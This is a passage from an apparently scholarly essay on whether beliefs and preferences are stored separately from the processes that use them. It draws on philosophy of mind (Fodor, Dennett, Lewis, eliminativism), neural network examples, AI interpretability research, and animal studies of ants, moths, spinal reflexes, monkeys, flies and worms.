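How the ant stores the distance matters more here than exactly what it measures. The ants kept the distance through capture, surgery and a move to another channel. After the biologists changed how the ants walked, the ants still acted on the total from the outward walk, which now took them to the wrong place. The second row of the table is also evidence against a fixed habit. If training had built "walk about 785 strides" into the ants' homing routine, the ants on stilts should have overshot again. The simpler explanation is that the ants store a new total on each outward walk, though they could have learnt a new habit in the meantime.

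So the ant appears to store a quantity separately from its walking routine, although nobody in this experiment found the quantity in the ant's brain or overwrote it directly. The home vector isn't a sentence, because it consists of a distance and a direction, with no subject, predicate or negation. It supports Gallistel and King's claim about memory much more than Fodor's claim about language.

### The 2023 revival

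Quilty-Dunn and colleagues looked for something closer to sentences. They list six features of a language of thought, which they expect to occur together, though a case need not have all six. The symbols have separate parts. Each part stays the same whatever role it fills, as JOHN does in JOHN LOVES MARY and MARY LOVES JOHN. Predicates apply to subjects. Some symbols stand for logical terms such as "not" and "or". Inferences can use the symbols automatically, without help from spoken language. The symbols can also represent abstract categories, such as bottles in general rather than a bottle of a particular shape.

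Defenders of this view draw much of their evidence from studies of vision. People who have seen a picture of a book may forget its colour but remember whether it was open, which suggests that memory stores the two features separately. In another experiment, people searched for pictures of a phone in a cup. They mistakenly responded to an egg in a pan more often than to a book on a table, so they seem to have represented the relation "x contains y" separately from the objects involved.

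The evidence from animals includes a test of reasoning by elimination. An experimenter hides one reward in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, then shows that A is empty. An animal that reasons "A or B, not A, therefore B" will choose B every time. An animal that only marks each cup as a possible hiding place will choose among the other three and pick B a third of the time. Griffin, an African grey parrot, chose the right cup on nearly every trial and did better than five-year-old children.

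Susan Carey, who helped design this test, doubts that young children have a concept of "or". In a related task with three cups, children up to about three choose the certain cup only half the time, and she thinks they imagine one possible outcome and treat it as fact. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues attribute these failures to the task's demands on memory. They cite a later experiment with transparent gumball machines, in which three-year-olds chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Griffin's result is hard to explain on Carey's account, but it comes from one parrot.

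The experiments closest to preferences study implicit attitudes, which are likes and dislikes that psychologists infer from how quickly people sort words and pictures. Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham told volunteers that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, that he was malicious. The volunteers' implicit attitudes depended on which shape then appeared, and they formed none when no shape followed. Psychologists long assumed that implicit attitudes were simple associations, but association alone should have left the volunteers neutral whichever shape appeared, because both "trustworthy" and "malicious" had appeared alongside Ibbonif's name.

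Lupyan, in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, objected that people find reasoning by rules far harder than they should if their minds run on logical symbols. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that the errors come from how the mind handles beliefs, not from the format of the beliefs. They can also point to evidence that people apply logic without being asked to. People are slower to reject "penguins fly" when it follows from premises they have just read, even if they are told to judge only whether it is believable. Both findings make sense if the rules are built in, since a person may follow a rule automatically without being able to inspect it, and so still do badly in a logic exam.

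Other commentators thought the six features were too easy to find. Adina Roskies and Colin Allen said the hypothesis had become almost empty. The reply is that the experiments could have come out differently. For example, if people always forgot a book's colour and its position together, we would have no reason to think memory holds them as separate parts. This reply seems right about separate parts, but the authors admit they are unsure whether the six features define a language of thought or are only symptoms of some deeper mechanism.

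A commentary by Oved, Krishnaswamy, Pustejovsky and Hartshorne bears more directly on Goetz's claim. They accept that people have language-like representations, but they tie a concept such as CAT to the procedures a person uses to recognise cats. On their account, a symbol is partly a summary of procedures, which makes data and rules harder to separate. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think recognising a cat merely triggers the concept, which has no parts of its own. They call this an in-house dispute and say the language of thought is compatible with either answer. But Goetz's claim depends on the answer, so a defender of the language of thought who wants to refute him must also show that concepts are separate from the procedures for recognising things.

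Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that minds contain images, associations and perhaps maps as well as sentence-like symbols. Even if they are right about everything they discuss, they have found a boundary between symbols and rules only in parts of the mind, and other parts may work quite differently.

### What the brain would need

Piccinini argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that psychologists can't settle the matter without looking at neurons. Defenders of Mentalese often treat the brain as an implementation detail, by analogy with a program that can run on different computers. Piccinini replies that a program can run only on a machine with the right organisation, such as a processor and a memory that work together in a certain way. Evidence about neurons is evidence about that organisation, and therefore about which symbols and rules a brain can have.

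Piccinini calls Fodor's version "Classical". It requires the brain to store digital symbols, like a computer's strings of ones and zeros, and to apply rules to them as a computer does. Piccinini thinks neuroscience has ruled this out. He accepts a "Nonclassical" version, in which some human brain states share part of the structure of natural language but do not store information digitally, and the processes that work on them respond to many features besides grammatical form. He thinks the evidence supports this version for something close to the speech people hear in their heads. That is a much narrower claim than Gallistel and King's, which covers insects too.

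If Piccinini is right, Goetz's opponents lose their clearest model of the boundary between stored contents and the algorithms that use them. Sven's rule could be separate from his sentences because it responded only to their form. A process that also responds to other features of the brain state is harder to describe apart from the contents it works on. But a store does not have to be digital to be separate. The water level in a tank varies continuously, and a gauge, a valve and an alarm can all respond to it. The ant's home vector could similarly be a continuous quantity that several processes use.

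### Whether preferences are stored in the same way

Nearly all of this evidence is about facts, such as how far away the nest is, which cup holds the reward and whether the book was open. Even the volunteers who came to dislike Ibbonif had learnt a fact about him, that he was malicious. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude from research of this kind that people use the new representations as beliefs. The volunteers presumably disliked malice before the experiment, and its result would have been the same whether that dislike was another stored sentence or part of the process that turns a description of someone into a feeling about him.

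The ant's home vector builds up during the whole outward walk, but the ant doesn't act on it until it has found food. The vector therefore looks like a belief about where the nest is, and something else makes the ant go there. That something might be a stored goal or just a switch in the ant's routine, and experiments that alter the ant's legs can't distinguish the two.

A better argument that some human desires are stored contents uses desires that people infer from other desires and beliefs. Sven's desire for a visa, for example, is new, so neither evolution nor long habit can have built it into him, and he will drop it if he hears that New Zealand no longer requires one. He can do this only if the content of the desire matches the content of the belief it came from. The argument doesn't cover the desires that such inferences start from. Sven may want to see New Zealand because he likes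 mountains, and he didn't infer that liking from anything. It could be a sentence in his desire box or a fact about how he responds to mountains.

Finding a sentence about a preference would not settle this either. In one experiment that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe, one-year-olds learnt that someone preferred one of two toys, and they looked longer when she later reached for the other. The infants had stored a belief about what she liked, not a preference of their own. Adults also have beliefs about their own preferences, and these can be false. If a man sincerely but wrongly thinks that he prefers the countryside, the sentence I PREFER THE COUNTRYSIDE is in his belief box.

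The belief and desire boxes raise another difficulty, because the same sentence, such as THERE IS BEER IN THE FRIDGE, can be in either one. An investigator who could read every sentence in someone's brain still couldn't tell from the words alone whether the person believed a sentence or wanted it to be true. She would have to find out what the rest of the brain does with the sentence, which means studying the procedures that Fodor's distinction was supposed to separate from it.

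## The view that beliefs and preferences belong to the whole agent, or do not exist

If an investigator has to study everything a brain does with a sentence before she can call it a belief or a desire, perhaps beliefs and desires are not parts of the brain. Some philosophers hold that they are patterns in what a person does and would do, and that these patterns are real however the person's brain works. Eliminativists think common sense requires beliefs and desires to be separate inner components, so if brains have no such components, nobody has ever believed or wanted anything. Goetz's description of the brain fits both views, but he can't be an eliminativist, because he says that people have preferences.

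### The queen that comes out early

Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Someone who takes the "physical stance" works from its circuits and voltages. Someone who takes the "design stance" works from its program and assumes the machine runs it correctly. Most opponents know neither, so they take the "intentional stance". They assume the computer wants to win, work out what it should believe about the position, and predict that it will make a good move given those beliefs. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires, and that there is no further question about whether it really has them.

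A designer of chess programs once complained to Dennett that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate and useful to an opponent, although no line of the program's code corresponded to it.

Suppose a chess program looks one move ahead and scores a position by counting the squares its pieces can move to. After each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, White's queen can move to four squares. From h5, it could move to 13. Bringing out the king's knight instead raises the knight's count only from three to five. The program therefore brings its queen out early, although nothing in its code treats the queen differently from any other piece. An opponent can count on this tendency, even though it isn't a separable component of the program. A programmer who wanted to remove it could reduce the reward for mobility, but this would also change how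 the program used its bishops and rooks.

The designer's phrase described a belief about good play, but "It wants to get its queen out early" would have predicted the same moves. The case therefore also fits Goetz's claim that no one can reliably tell beliefs from preferences.

Jerry Fodor replied that his theory requires symbols only for the thoughts a mind passes through. The chess program does contain symbols for the positions it compares, which are steps in its processing. "Better get the queen out early" is never one of those steps, so his theory doesn't require a symbol for it.

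This reply protects Fodor's theory but leaves it with a difficulty about aims that people never formulate, such as keeping conversations away from money. Fodor can say that such a habit is only a by-product of someone's real desires. Dennett would say that someone has the aim if it predicts what she does in many different conversations. Many of the preferences that Goetz expects to find in the algorithms are of this kind, so he needs Dennett's answer.

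### Real patterns

Dennett's critics suspected him of treating beliefs as useful fictions. He replied in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every detail. One of his examples is a picture of alternating solid blocks of black and white dots, with some dots the wrong colour.

Suppose the picture has 900 dots. Listing the colour of each takes 900 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no answer. If only nine dots don't fit the blocks, someone can state the rule for the blocks and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 dots, so the exceptions take 90 bits and the rule adds only a few more. The blocks are a real pattern even though they don't fit the picture perfectly. If someone tossed a coin for each dot to decide whether to reverse its colour, the rule would save nothing and the pattern would be gone.

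Dennett also compared beliefs and desires to gliders in the Game of Life, and thought they were real in the same way. The game is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Gliders are groups of five cells that travel diagonally, one square every four steps. The cells themselves don't move, and the rule doesn't mention gliders. But someone who tracks gliders can predict where they will be a thousand steps later without working out the state of every cell, as long as nothing gets in their way.

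Dennett accepts that conflicting interpretations of an agent can fit equally well, because a real pattern can have exceptions. Each interpretation explains some behavior that the other treats as noise. One observer might say that the chess program wants only to win and wrongly believes that early queen moves help. Another might say that it wants an active queen as well as a win. If both predict its moves equally well, then on Dennett's view there is no fact about whether the early queen moves show a bias or a preference.

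### Interpreting Karl

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined an investigator who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. The investigator must work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from the physical facts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) contrasts Lewis's investigator, who may look inside Karl's head, with Donald Davidson's interpreter, who may use only Karl's behaviour.

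She needs principles to connect the two sets of facts. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is that they should mostly be the ones someone with his history and evidence would have. Suppose Karl carries an umbrella on a dry morning. A belief that it will rain and a desire to stay dry would explain this, but so would a belief that it will stay dry and a desire to get wet while carrying a closed umbrella. The second principle rules out the latter pair, because people with lives like Karl's rarely have that desire.

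Lewis accepted that when no interpretation fits perfectly, different compromises may be equally good. But he thought that if two conflicting interpretations of Karl both fitted perfectly, this would only prove that philosophers hadn't yet found all the principles.

Lewis can use facts about Karl's brain without having to look for a separate component for each belief. He later suggested that the plural "beliefs" may be misleading, and that people have beliefs in the way they have the mumps, which is one illness despite its plural name. Karl may have a single complicated state that represents how he takes the world to be. "He believes that it will rain" then describes part of what this state represents rather than one of its physical parts.

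### The closed bridge

Eric Schwitzgebel compares believing something to having a character trait. A brave person tends to stand firm, to feel less panic and to notice what needs doing, and nobody expects her bravery to be a separate part of her brain. In Schwitzgebel's account, someone believes a proposition to the extent that she has the dispositions people associate with believing it. These include what she would say and do, what would surprise her and what she would conclude.

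One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Ben, who reads that the bridge on his route to work will be closed for a month. He understands this and plans another route, but the next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual, and he makes the same mistake later in the week. If somebody asked him whether the bridge was open, he would say no. Schwitzgebel thinks Ben is in between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed. On this view, once someone has listed what Ben says, does and feels in each situation, there is nothing left to discover about what he "really" believes.

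A defender of belief boxes would say that Ben has the sentence THE BRIDGE IS CLOSED in his belief box and fails to use it when he drives. That is a definite claim about his brain that could be wrong. Schwitzgebel's account makes no such claim, so it is compatible with almost anything neuroscientists might find. For the same reason, it doesn't explain why Ben goes wrong when he drives but not in conversation.

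The same applies to preferences. A man who says he prefers the countryside but turns down every chance to live there may partly prefer it, rather than simply being wrong about himself.

### Are patterns too cheap?

If beliefs are only patterns that help with prediction, too many things may have them. Dennett himself raised the case of a lectern. If we suppose that it wants to stay where it is and believes that it is already there, we correctly predict that it won't move. He excluded the lectern because we could already predict this without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

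The thermostat is harder to exclude. Anyone can predict what it will do by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder. Dennett accepted that it has very thin beliefs, and thought that it differs from a person in degree. If the same thermostat controlled the temperature of a water tank instead, its states would be about the water, although nothing inside it had changed. The more senses and ways to act a system has, the harder it is to connect it to a different part of the world without changing how it works inside. Chalmers also accepts that a thermostat plausibly has goals and represents the temperature, but he calls these "generalized" propositional attitudes to avoid implying that it has a mind.

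Having to grant thermostats minimal beliefs is a minor problem for this view. Ned Block raised a more serious one in 1981. He imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in an enormous table of every sensible conversation of a certain length. Its behavior would match that of an intelligent speaker, but it would do no reasoning. Lewis can deny that this machine thinks because his interpreter knows how it works. Dennett can reply that nobody could build the table, but this is a weaker answer, because the machine would still count as a thinker on his account if somebody did.

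A pattern can also be easy to find because of the method used to find it. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) uses Dennett's idea to argue that grammar can be real in both brains and language models, even if neither has a circuit that implements it exactly. It also warns that researchers with a flexible enough method for reading a network can find structure that isn't there. If the method adds most of the structure, it hasn't produced the shorter description of the network that Dennett asked for.

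### The case for eliminativism

Eliminativists think that folk psychology is a theory, and that people should conclude that beliefs and desires don't exist if a better theory has no place for them. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which they now think never existed. But a bad theory can also be about real things, as Ptolemy's theory of the planets was.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, tried to show that beliefs could turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, rather than to be real things that earlier theories misdescribed, like planets. They began by arguing that common sense is committed to separate, meaningful inner states, which they called propositional modularity. Common sense seems to allow a person to gain or lose beliefs one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten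 only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

On the common-sense view, one belief can also be active while another is idle. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either fact would show that the butler is lying, but on this view there is a fact about whether Clouseau reasoned from one, the other or both. The same is true of desires. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she could do either at her office. She may go there only because she wants to see the assistant, even though she would have gone for the e-mail alone.

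Ramsey and colleagues then argued that some neural networks store information in a way that leaves these questions without answers. They claimed only that if such networks give the best account of human memory, there are no beliefs. They took no position on whether the networks do.

### A network with sixteen propositions

Their example, Network A, had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. Its task was to classify sixteen propositions as true or false. They coded each proposition as 16 digits, of which the first eight stood for the animal and the last eight for the feature:

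| Proposition | Animal | Feature | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | true |
| Dogs have fins | 11000011 | 00001100 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

A network of this type works in two steps. Each hidden unit multiplies every input digit xᵢ by a connection weight wᵢⱼ, adds the results to a fixed number bⱼ called its bias, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

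hⱼ = s(bⱼ + w₁ⱼx₁ + … + w₁₆ⱼx₁₆).

The output unit does the same with the four values of h. Network A therefore had 64 + 4 = 68 weights and five biases. A standard learning procedure adjusted them until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

No weight is specific to one proposition. The seventh digit is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats and fish, so the weights on that input affect the output for all six training propositions about dogs. The four weights to the output unit affect the output for all sixteen. The network has no separate record of "Cats have fur" or "Dogs have fur", so it makes no sense to ask whether it used the first when it classified the second. It also gave the right output for "Cats have legs", which was not among the sixteen.

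Network A is the clearest example so far of what Goetz describes. Ramsey and colleagues quote Paul Smolensky, who observed that researchers usually take a network's weights to encode its knowledge, and that the weights also serve as the program does in an ordinary computer. Network A uses the same 73 numbers to store facts and to compute answers. But it is not a brain, so it can't confirm Goetz's claim about brains.

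Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network, B, on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and they found no identifiable group of weights that corresponded to the extra proposition. Many possible networks could represent the information that dogs have fur, and they concluded that these networks share no feature that the theory of such networks can describe. Common sense, by contrast, treats people who believe that dogs have fur as alike in a way that matters for psychology.

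This comparison doesn't isolate what the new proposition added, because Network B was trained separately rather than by teaching Network A one more proposition. Two networks trained separately can end up with very different weights even if they learn exactly the same propositions.

The codes even allow an engineer to add "Fish have eggs" to Network A by hand. The ninth and tenth digits are 0 in all sixteen original propositions, and a weight has no effect when its input is 0, so she can change the weights on those two inputs without affecting any of the sixteen outputs. "Eggs" turns on inputs 9, 10 and 13, while "fins" turns on 13 and 14. If she copies the four weights on input 14 to input 9 and sets the four on input 10 to zero, the hidden units will respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they do to "Fish have fins", and the output will be "true". The output for "Dogs have eggs" will be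 "false", since it is "false" for "Dogs have fins".

The trick relies on two inputs that no other proposition uses. It wouldn't work for "Dogs have fur", because other propositions use all of its inputs. So Ramsey and colleagues are probably right about most of what Network A stores, but training a second network was a poor way to show it.

### Looking at activity instead of weights

Several critics thought that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for beliefs in the wrong place, and that a belief might be a point in the space of a network's hidden-unit activations. For example, when Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units settle at 0.21, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.12. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and other propositions produce other points.

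Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, and they hold thousands of other beliefs at the same time. A network has only one pattern of activity at a time, and it has the pattern for a given proposition only while somebody is presenting that proposition. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that a lasting belief might instead be the network's disposition to produce the pattern. But the same weights produce all the patterns, so nobody can say, as Clouseau's case requires, that one of these dispositions played a part in a particular inference while another did not.

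Patterns of activity are a better answer to the objection that different networks have nothing in common. In 1987, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. They trained it three times from different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, but when they grouped the patterns of hidden activity by similarity, they found nearly the same groups each time, with vowels apart from consonants. Andy Clark used this result against Ramsey and colleagues, because it shows that two networks can share an organisation that nobody would notice by comparing their weights one by one. This answers the claim about what believers have in common, but it doesn't show that beliefs are separately active.

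Networks like A are also doubtful models of human memory. If someone tells Henry once where the keys are, he will remember it without forgetting anything else. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. While it learned the second set of sums, it lost most of the first. Ramsey and colleagues can accept such results, because they never claimed that their networks model people accurately. But without that claim, their argument gives no reason to doubt that people have beliefs.

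### Does common sense require separate beliefs?

The argument also fails if common sense makes no claim about how brains store beliefs. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stich had pointed out that most defenders of sentences in the head offer them as the best scientific hypothesis about belief, not as part of what the word means. If they are only a hypothesis, and it fails, people could conclude that beliefs are something else. Ramsey and colleagues need the stronger claim that nothing can be a belief unless it is a separate inner state. They admitted that the choice between giving up a concept and revising it is "bound to be a judgment call".

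Alice's case is their best evidence. Dennett and Schwitzgebel could try to identify which desire made her go to the office by asking whether she would have gone without it. But either desire alone would have been enough. They can look for finer differences, such as whether she thought about the assistant on the way or went to his desk first. If those don't settle it, they have to say that there was no fact about which desire made her go. Most people would find that odd, but less odd than the claim that Alice wanted nothing.

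### A present-day test

Chalmers proposes to look for propositional attitudes in trained networks, a project he calls propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is "thought logging", which means using an AI system's internal states to keep a running list of its beliefs and aims. He doesn't assume that each attitude has its own component. One method he reviews comes close to a test for separability. Kevin Meng and colleagues found activity in the middle layers of a language model that mattered for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed the model so that it answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when given "Rome has a tower called". The edit therefore changed only some of the behaviours that depend on the fact. Chalmers adds that such methods have not yet been extended to goals.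 Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that looking inside can't distinguish a belief from something an agent merely accepts for a purpose. A builder who budgets for the highest likely price may not believe that she will pay it. Observers can find out only by watching how she treats the figure when the evidence or the stakes change, and Friedman and Duede think the same is true of language models. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises the older worry that several conflicting lists may fit a system equally well, in which case there is no single log to recover.

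### What would favour each view

Suppose a neuroscientist could weaken Clouseau's knowledge that the hotel is closed. If he then stopped using that fact in every inference but still reasoned normally about trains, Fodor would have the separate component his view needs. Dennett could still describe Clouseau's beliefs as patterns, but he would have to admit that the patterns correspond to parts of the brain. If every such attempt also disturbed dozens of unrelated beliefs, Fodor's view would be hard to defend, and the choice would be between Dennett and the eliminativists.

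That choice depends on whether predictions based on beliefs and desires keep working. When a friend says she will be on Tuesday's three o'clock flight, people who know nothing about her brain can usually predict where she will be that afternoon. Dennett uses the term "real pattern" for this kind of success, which is strong evidence against eliminativism. To overcome it, an eliminativist would need a theory that predicts such things at least as well and contains nothing resembling a belief or a preference. A better theory of neurons might not be enough because, as Chalmers argues, a description in terms of goals and beliefs can include reasons and similarities that a complete account of the mechanism would leave out.

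Evidence against the pattern view would be cases in which observers agree about everything a person says and does in a wide range of situations, but still have to attribute conflicting preferences to her. One or two such cases would count little against the view, since Dennett already allows for them. If they were common, what a person prefers would often depend on who was describing her, and anyone who wanted to act on her preferences would have to choose a description first.

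## Reflexes and small nervous systems

Biologists can best test Goetz's claim on circuits they can trace from sense organ to muscle. His own examples are simple enough for this: a moth circling a lamp, a child touching something hot, and monkeys that easily learn to fear snakes.

### The moth at the lamp

In *Ethics is not geometry*, Goetz supposed that a moth steers by keeping the moon at a constant angle. This gives a straight course because the moon is so far away, but doing the same with a nearby lamp makes the moth spiral around it. He asked whether the moth has a belief about the moon, a preference towards it or only an instinctive motor program, and whether a moth circling a lamp believes the lamp is the moon. He knew the moon explanation was controversial, but expected rival explanations to raise similar questions.

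In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) found evidence for one of these rivals. They filmed wild insects around lamps in Costa Rica and, in a laboratory, glued tiny markers to others so that cameras could record how they tilted. Most of the insects flew at right angles to the light with their backs towards it. The sky is normally the brightest region outdoors, so an insect that keeps its back to it stays level. Beside a lamp, the same response tilts the insect into a turn around it. Above a lamp, the response flips the insect upside down and sends it into a dive.

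To test whether insects steer by a lamp as if it were the moon, researchers switched from one lamp to another while insects were circling. An insect using the lamp as a compass should have kept the new lamp on the same side of its body. In 25 of the 37 recordings where an insect then circled the second lamp, it reversed direction, putting the light on its other side. The findings apply only near the lamp, and some species, such as the oleander hawkmoth, flew over the laboratory lamps undisturbed.

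A version of Goetz's question remains. Does the moth believe that the lamp is the sky, prefer to have light on its back, or just roll towards the light? But the new explanation makes the moth look simpler, more like the kettle than the thermostat. To steer by the moon on different courses, a moth would have to hold different angles, and a biologist could look for a stored angle like the thermostat's stored 20. A moth that turns its back to the light always has the same target. Fabian and colleagues simulated insects with a rule of this kind and no stored course, and they circled, stalled and flipped as the real ones had.

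Someone who ties belief and desire to function could say that a moth circling a lamp is making a mistake, because the function of the response is to keep the insect upright. Goetz objects that people who use contraception also defeat the evolutionary purpose of a desire, and most of us don't call that a mistake. His objection works better for people than for moths, because couples who use contraception have other aims that explain their behavior, while nobody has found an aim that a moth achieves by crashing under a lamp.

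### The hand on the hot surface

The child who pulls its hand away may value not being burned and believe that hot things burn, may dislike touching hot things, or may have an evolved motor program. Goetz asks whether our answer changes if the spinal cord moves the hand without involving the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The spinal cord can learn, but many people think of its reflexes as fixed and so would choose the motor program in that case.

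In *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024) describe experiments on pairs of rats whose spinal cords had been cut above the part that controls the hind legs. One rat got a shock to a leg muscle whenever it straightened the leg, and it gradually held the leg bent for longer. Its partner got the same shocks at the same moments, regardless of its own leg's position, and didn't learn to keep the leg bent. The cord must therefore have responded to the relation between the leg's position and the shock.

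Aya Takeoka and her colleagues used a similar method with mice to find the neurons responsible. Her institute, RIKEN, reports in *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* that the mice learned within ten minutes to keep a leg raised, and that their spinal cords still had the memory a day later. Disabling certain neurons near the back of the cord prevented learning, but silencing them later did not affect what the cord had already learned. Silencing another group, nearer the front, on the second day made the cord behave as if it had never learned.

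The spinal cord's own organisation therefore separates neurons for learning from neurons for recall, but it doesn't separate belief from preference. Nobody has found a part of this circuit that represents which leg positions bring a shock separately from the tendency to avoid them.

Some of what a rat learns this way may be stored outside the spinal cord. Grau and colleagues trained rats for half an hour and then removed the stretch of cord that the learning depends on. The rats kept holding their legs bent. The response faded when the experimenters blocked the chemical signal from nerve to muscle, and the trained muscle appeared to have more receptors for that signal. A stronger junction between nerve and muscle only makes the muscle contract more, so it can't serve as a premise about shocks.

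A trained reflex can also persist after it is disconnected from the preference that produced it. Jonathan Wolpaw's group rewarded monkeys with fruit juice for changing the strength of a spinal reflex. After long training, the researchers cut the spinal cord above the reflex pathway, and the change remained. The monkeys' wish for juice could no longer affect the reflex, so nobody could correctly infer a current preference from it.

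These experiments suggest that Goetz's question about the child can be answered. The first jerk of the hand is a spinal response, partly innate and partly tuned by early movements. But a child who has been burned will also refuse to touch a glowing stove and may warn a younger brother about it. She uses one fact in several ways, as the fact-storing animal does with yew. She probably has both a reflex and a belief, and experimenters can find out which one moves her hand in a given case.

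### The monkey and the snake

Goetz's third example comes from Cook and Mineka's *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (1989). Monkeys raised in a laboratory usually have little fear of snakes, but most learn to fear them by watching another monkey that is frightened of one. Cook and Mineka wanted to know whether monkeys would learn to fear anything they saw another monkey fear.

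Experimenters edited videotapes so that the same terrified monkey appeared to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory-raised monkeys watched one version or the other over 12 sessions. Each session had two tapes, and each tape had six one-minute scenes of terror. The experimenters then put the object from the tapes between each monkey and some food, to see whether the monkey would reach over it. Monkeys that had watched the snake tapes learned to fear snakes, but those that had watched the flower tapes did not learn to fear flowers. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

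The monkeys could learn about flowers in other ways, since in a related experiment they learned at roughly the same rate whether pictures of snakes or of flowers signalled a reward. Their selective learning of fear is hard to reconcile with the geometrical picture that Goetz argues against. If a monkey stored the proposition "that monkey is afraid of X" and applied a neutral rule such as "fear what others fear", it shouldn't matter whether X was a snake or a flower.

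A defender of stored beliefs could say that the monkeys start with different expectations about snakes and flowers. Suppose a monkey is 10 per cent sure that snakes are dangerous and 0.1 per cent sure that flowers are, and that another monkey is 50 times more likely to show terror at an object if it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, seeing that terror once would make the monkey 85 per cent sure about snakes but only 5 per cent sure about flowers. The readiness to fear snakes would then be a belief, used by a rule that treats snakes and flowers alike.

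On that account, enough scenes of terror should produce a fear of flowers as well. A second independent scene would raise the figure to 71 per cent. The monkeys watched 144 scenes without learning to fear flowers, which suggests that the difference lies in how they learn. The evidence isn't decisive, because they saw the same few performances repeatedly.

Whichever account is right, the readiness is a tendency to acquire a preference against snakes rather than the preference itself, since a monkey that has never seen another monkey show fear of a snake will usually reach past one. Once people have the fear, it can conflict with what they believe. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, proposed that the brain has a specialised system for such fears, automatic and mostly beyond conscious control. Someone who is afraid of a snake she knows to be rubber can easily tell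 the belief from the fear, despite Goetz's second corollary.

### A smell and a shock

Biologists can trace a learned fear in fruit flies to particular connections between neurons. The memory forms in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the fly's brain.

1. Each mushroom body has about 2,000 cells that respond to smells. Any one smell activates only a small fraction of them.
2. These cells connect to a few dozen output neurons. Activity in some output neurons makes the fly approach, and activity in others makes it leave.
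3. An electric shock activates neurons that release dopamine onto the connections to certain approach neurons.
4. Dopamine weakens the connections from the cells that the smell has just activated.
5. When the fly meets the smell again, it excites the approach neurons less than before, and the fly leaves.

Suppose a smell activates 100 cells in a fly's brain, and each cell adds one unit to the total for approach and one to the total for leaving. The totals are equal, so the fly is indifferent. If a shock halves the strength of the 100 connections to the approach neurons, the totals become 50 for approach and 100 for leaving. A second smell also activates 100 cells, 20 of which it shares with the first. Its total for approach is now 90, because 80 of its connections are intact and 20 have half their strength. Its total for leaving is still 100, so the fly is now slightly wary of a smell that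 was never paired with a shock.

The weakened connections could store a belief that the smell comes before a shock, a preference for being somewhere else, or an instruction to leave. They don't store an instruction to make a particular movement, because experimenters usually train flies in a closed tube and test them where two corridors meet, and the flies turn left or right depending on where the smell is.

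It is harder to tell a belief from a preference. In 2009 Adam Claridge-Chang, Gero Miesenböck and their colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons while flies smelled an odour. The flies later avoided the odour, although they had received no shock. They may have falsely believed that it came before a shock, or they may have acquired a dislike that wasn't about shocks, since they would behave the same way in either case.

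Memories of food are a little easier to separate from motivation. A fly that has learned that a smell comes with sugar will follow the smell when it is hungry but largely ignore it when it is full. If it goes hungry again, it follows the smell without further training, so the memory has stayed the same while the fly's motivation has changed. But hunger might only switch a reflex on and off. A fly that used the same memory for some purpose other than eating would be stronger evidence of a belief.

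### The worm's remembered temperature

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but its memory for temperature comes closer to a real separation. *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes how worms raised with food at one temperature later crawl towards it. Worms that have gone hungry at that temperature for several hours disperse or avoid it.

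The worm detects changes in temperature with a neuron called AFD, which responds only to warming above a certain threshold. This threshold records the temperature the worm has just been in, and the worm's preferred temperature must depend on something else. Many biologists had thought the threshold was the memory of the preferred temperature, because it moves when the worm lives somewhere warmer or cooler. *Integration of plasticity mechanisms within a single sensory neuron of C. elegans* (Hawk, Calvo and colleagues, 2017) tested this by training worms at 15, 20 or 25 degrees and then keeping them all at 20 for half an hour. The threshold moved to 20 in every group, but the worms still headed for the temperature they were trained at.

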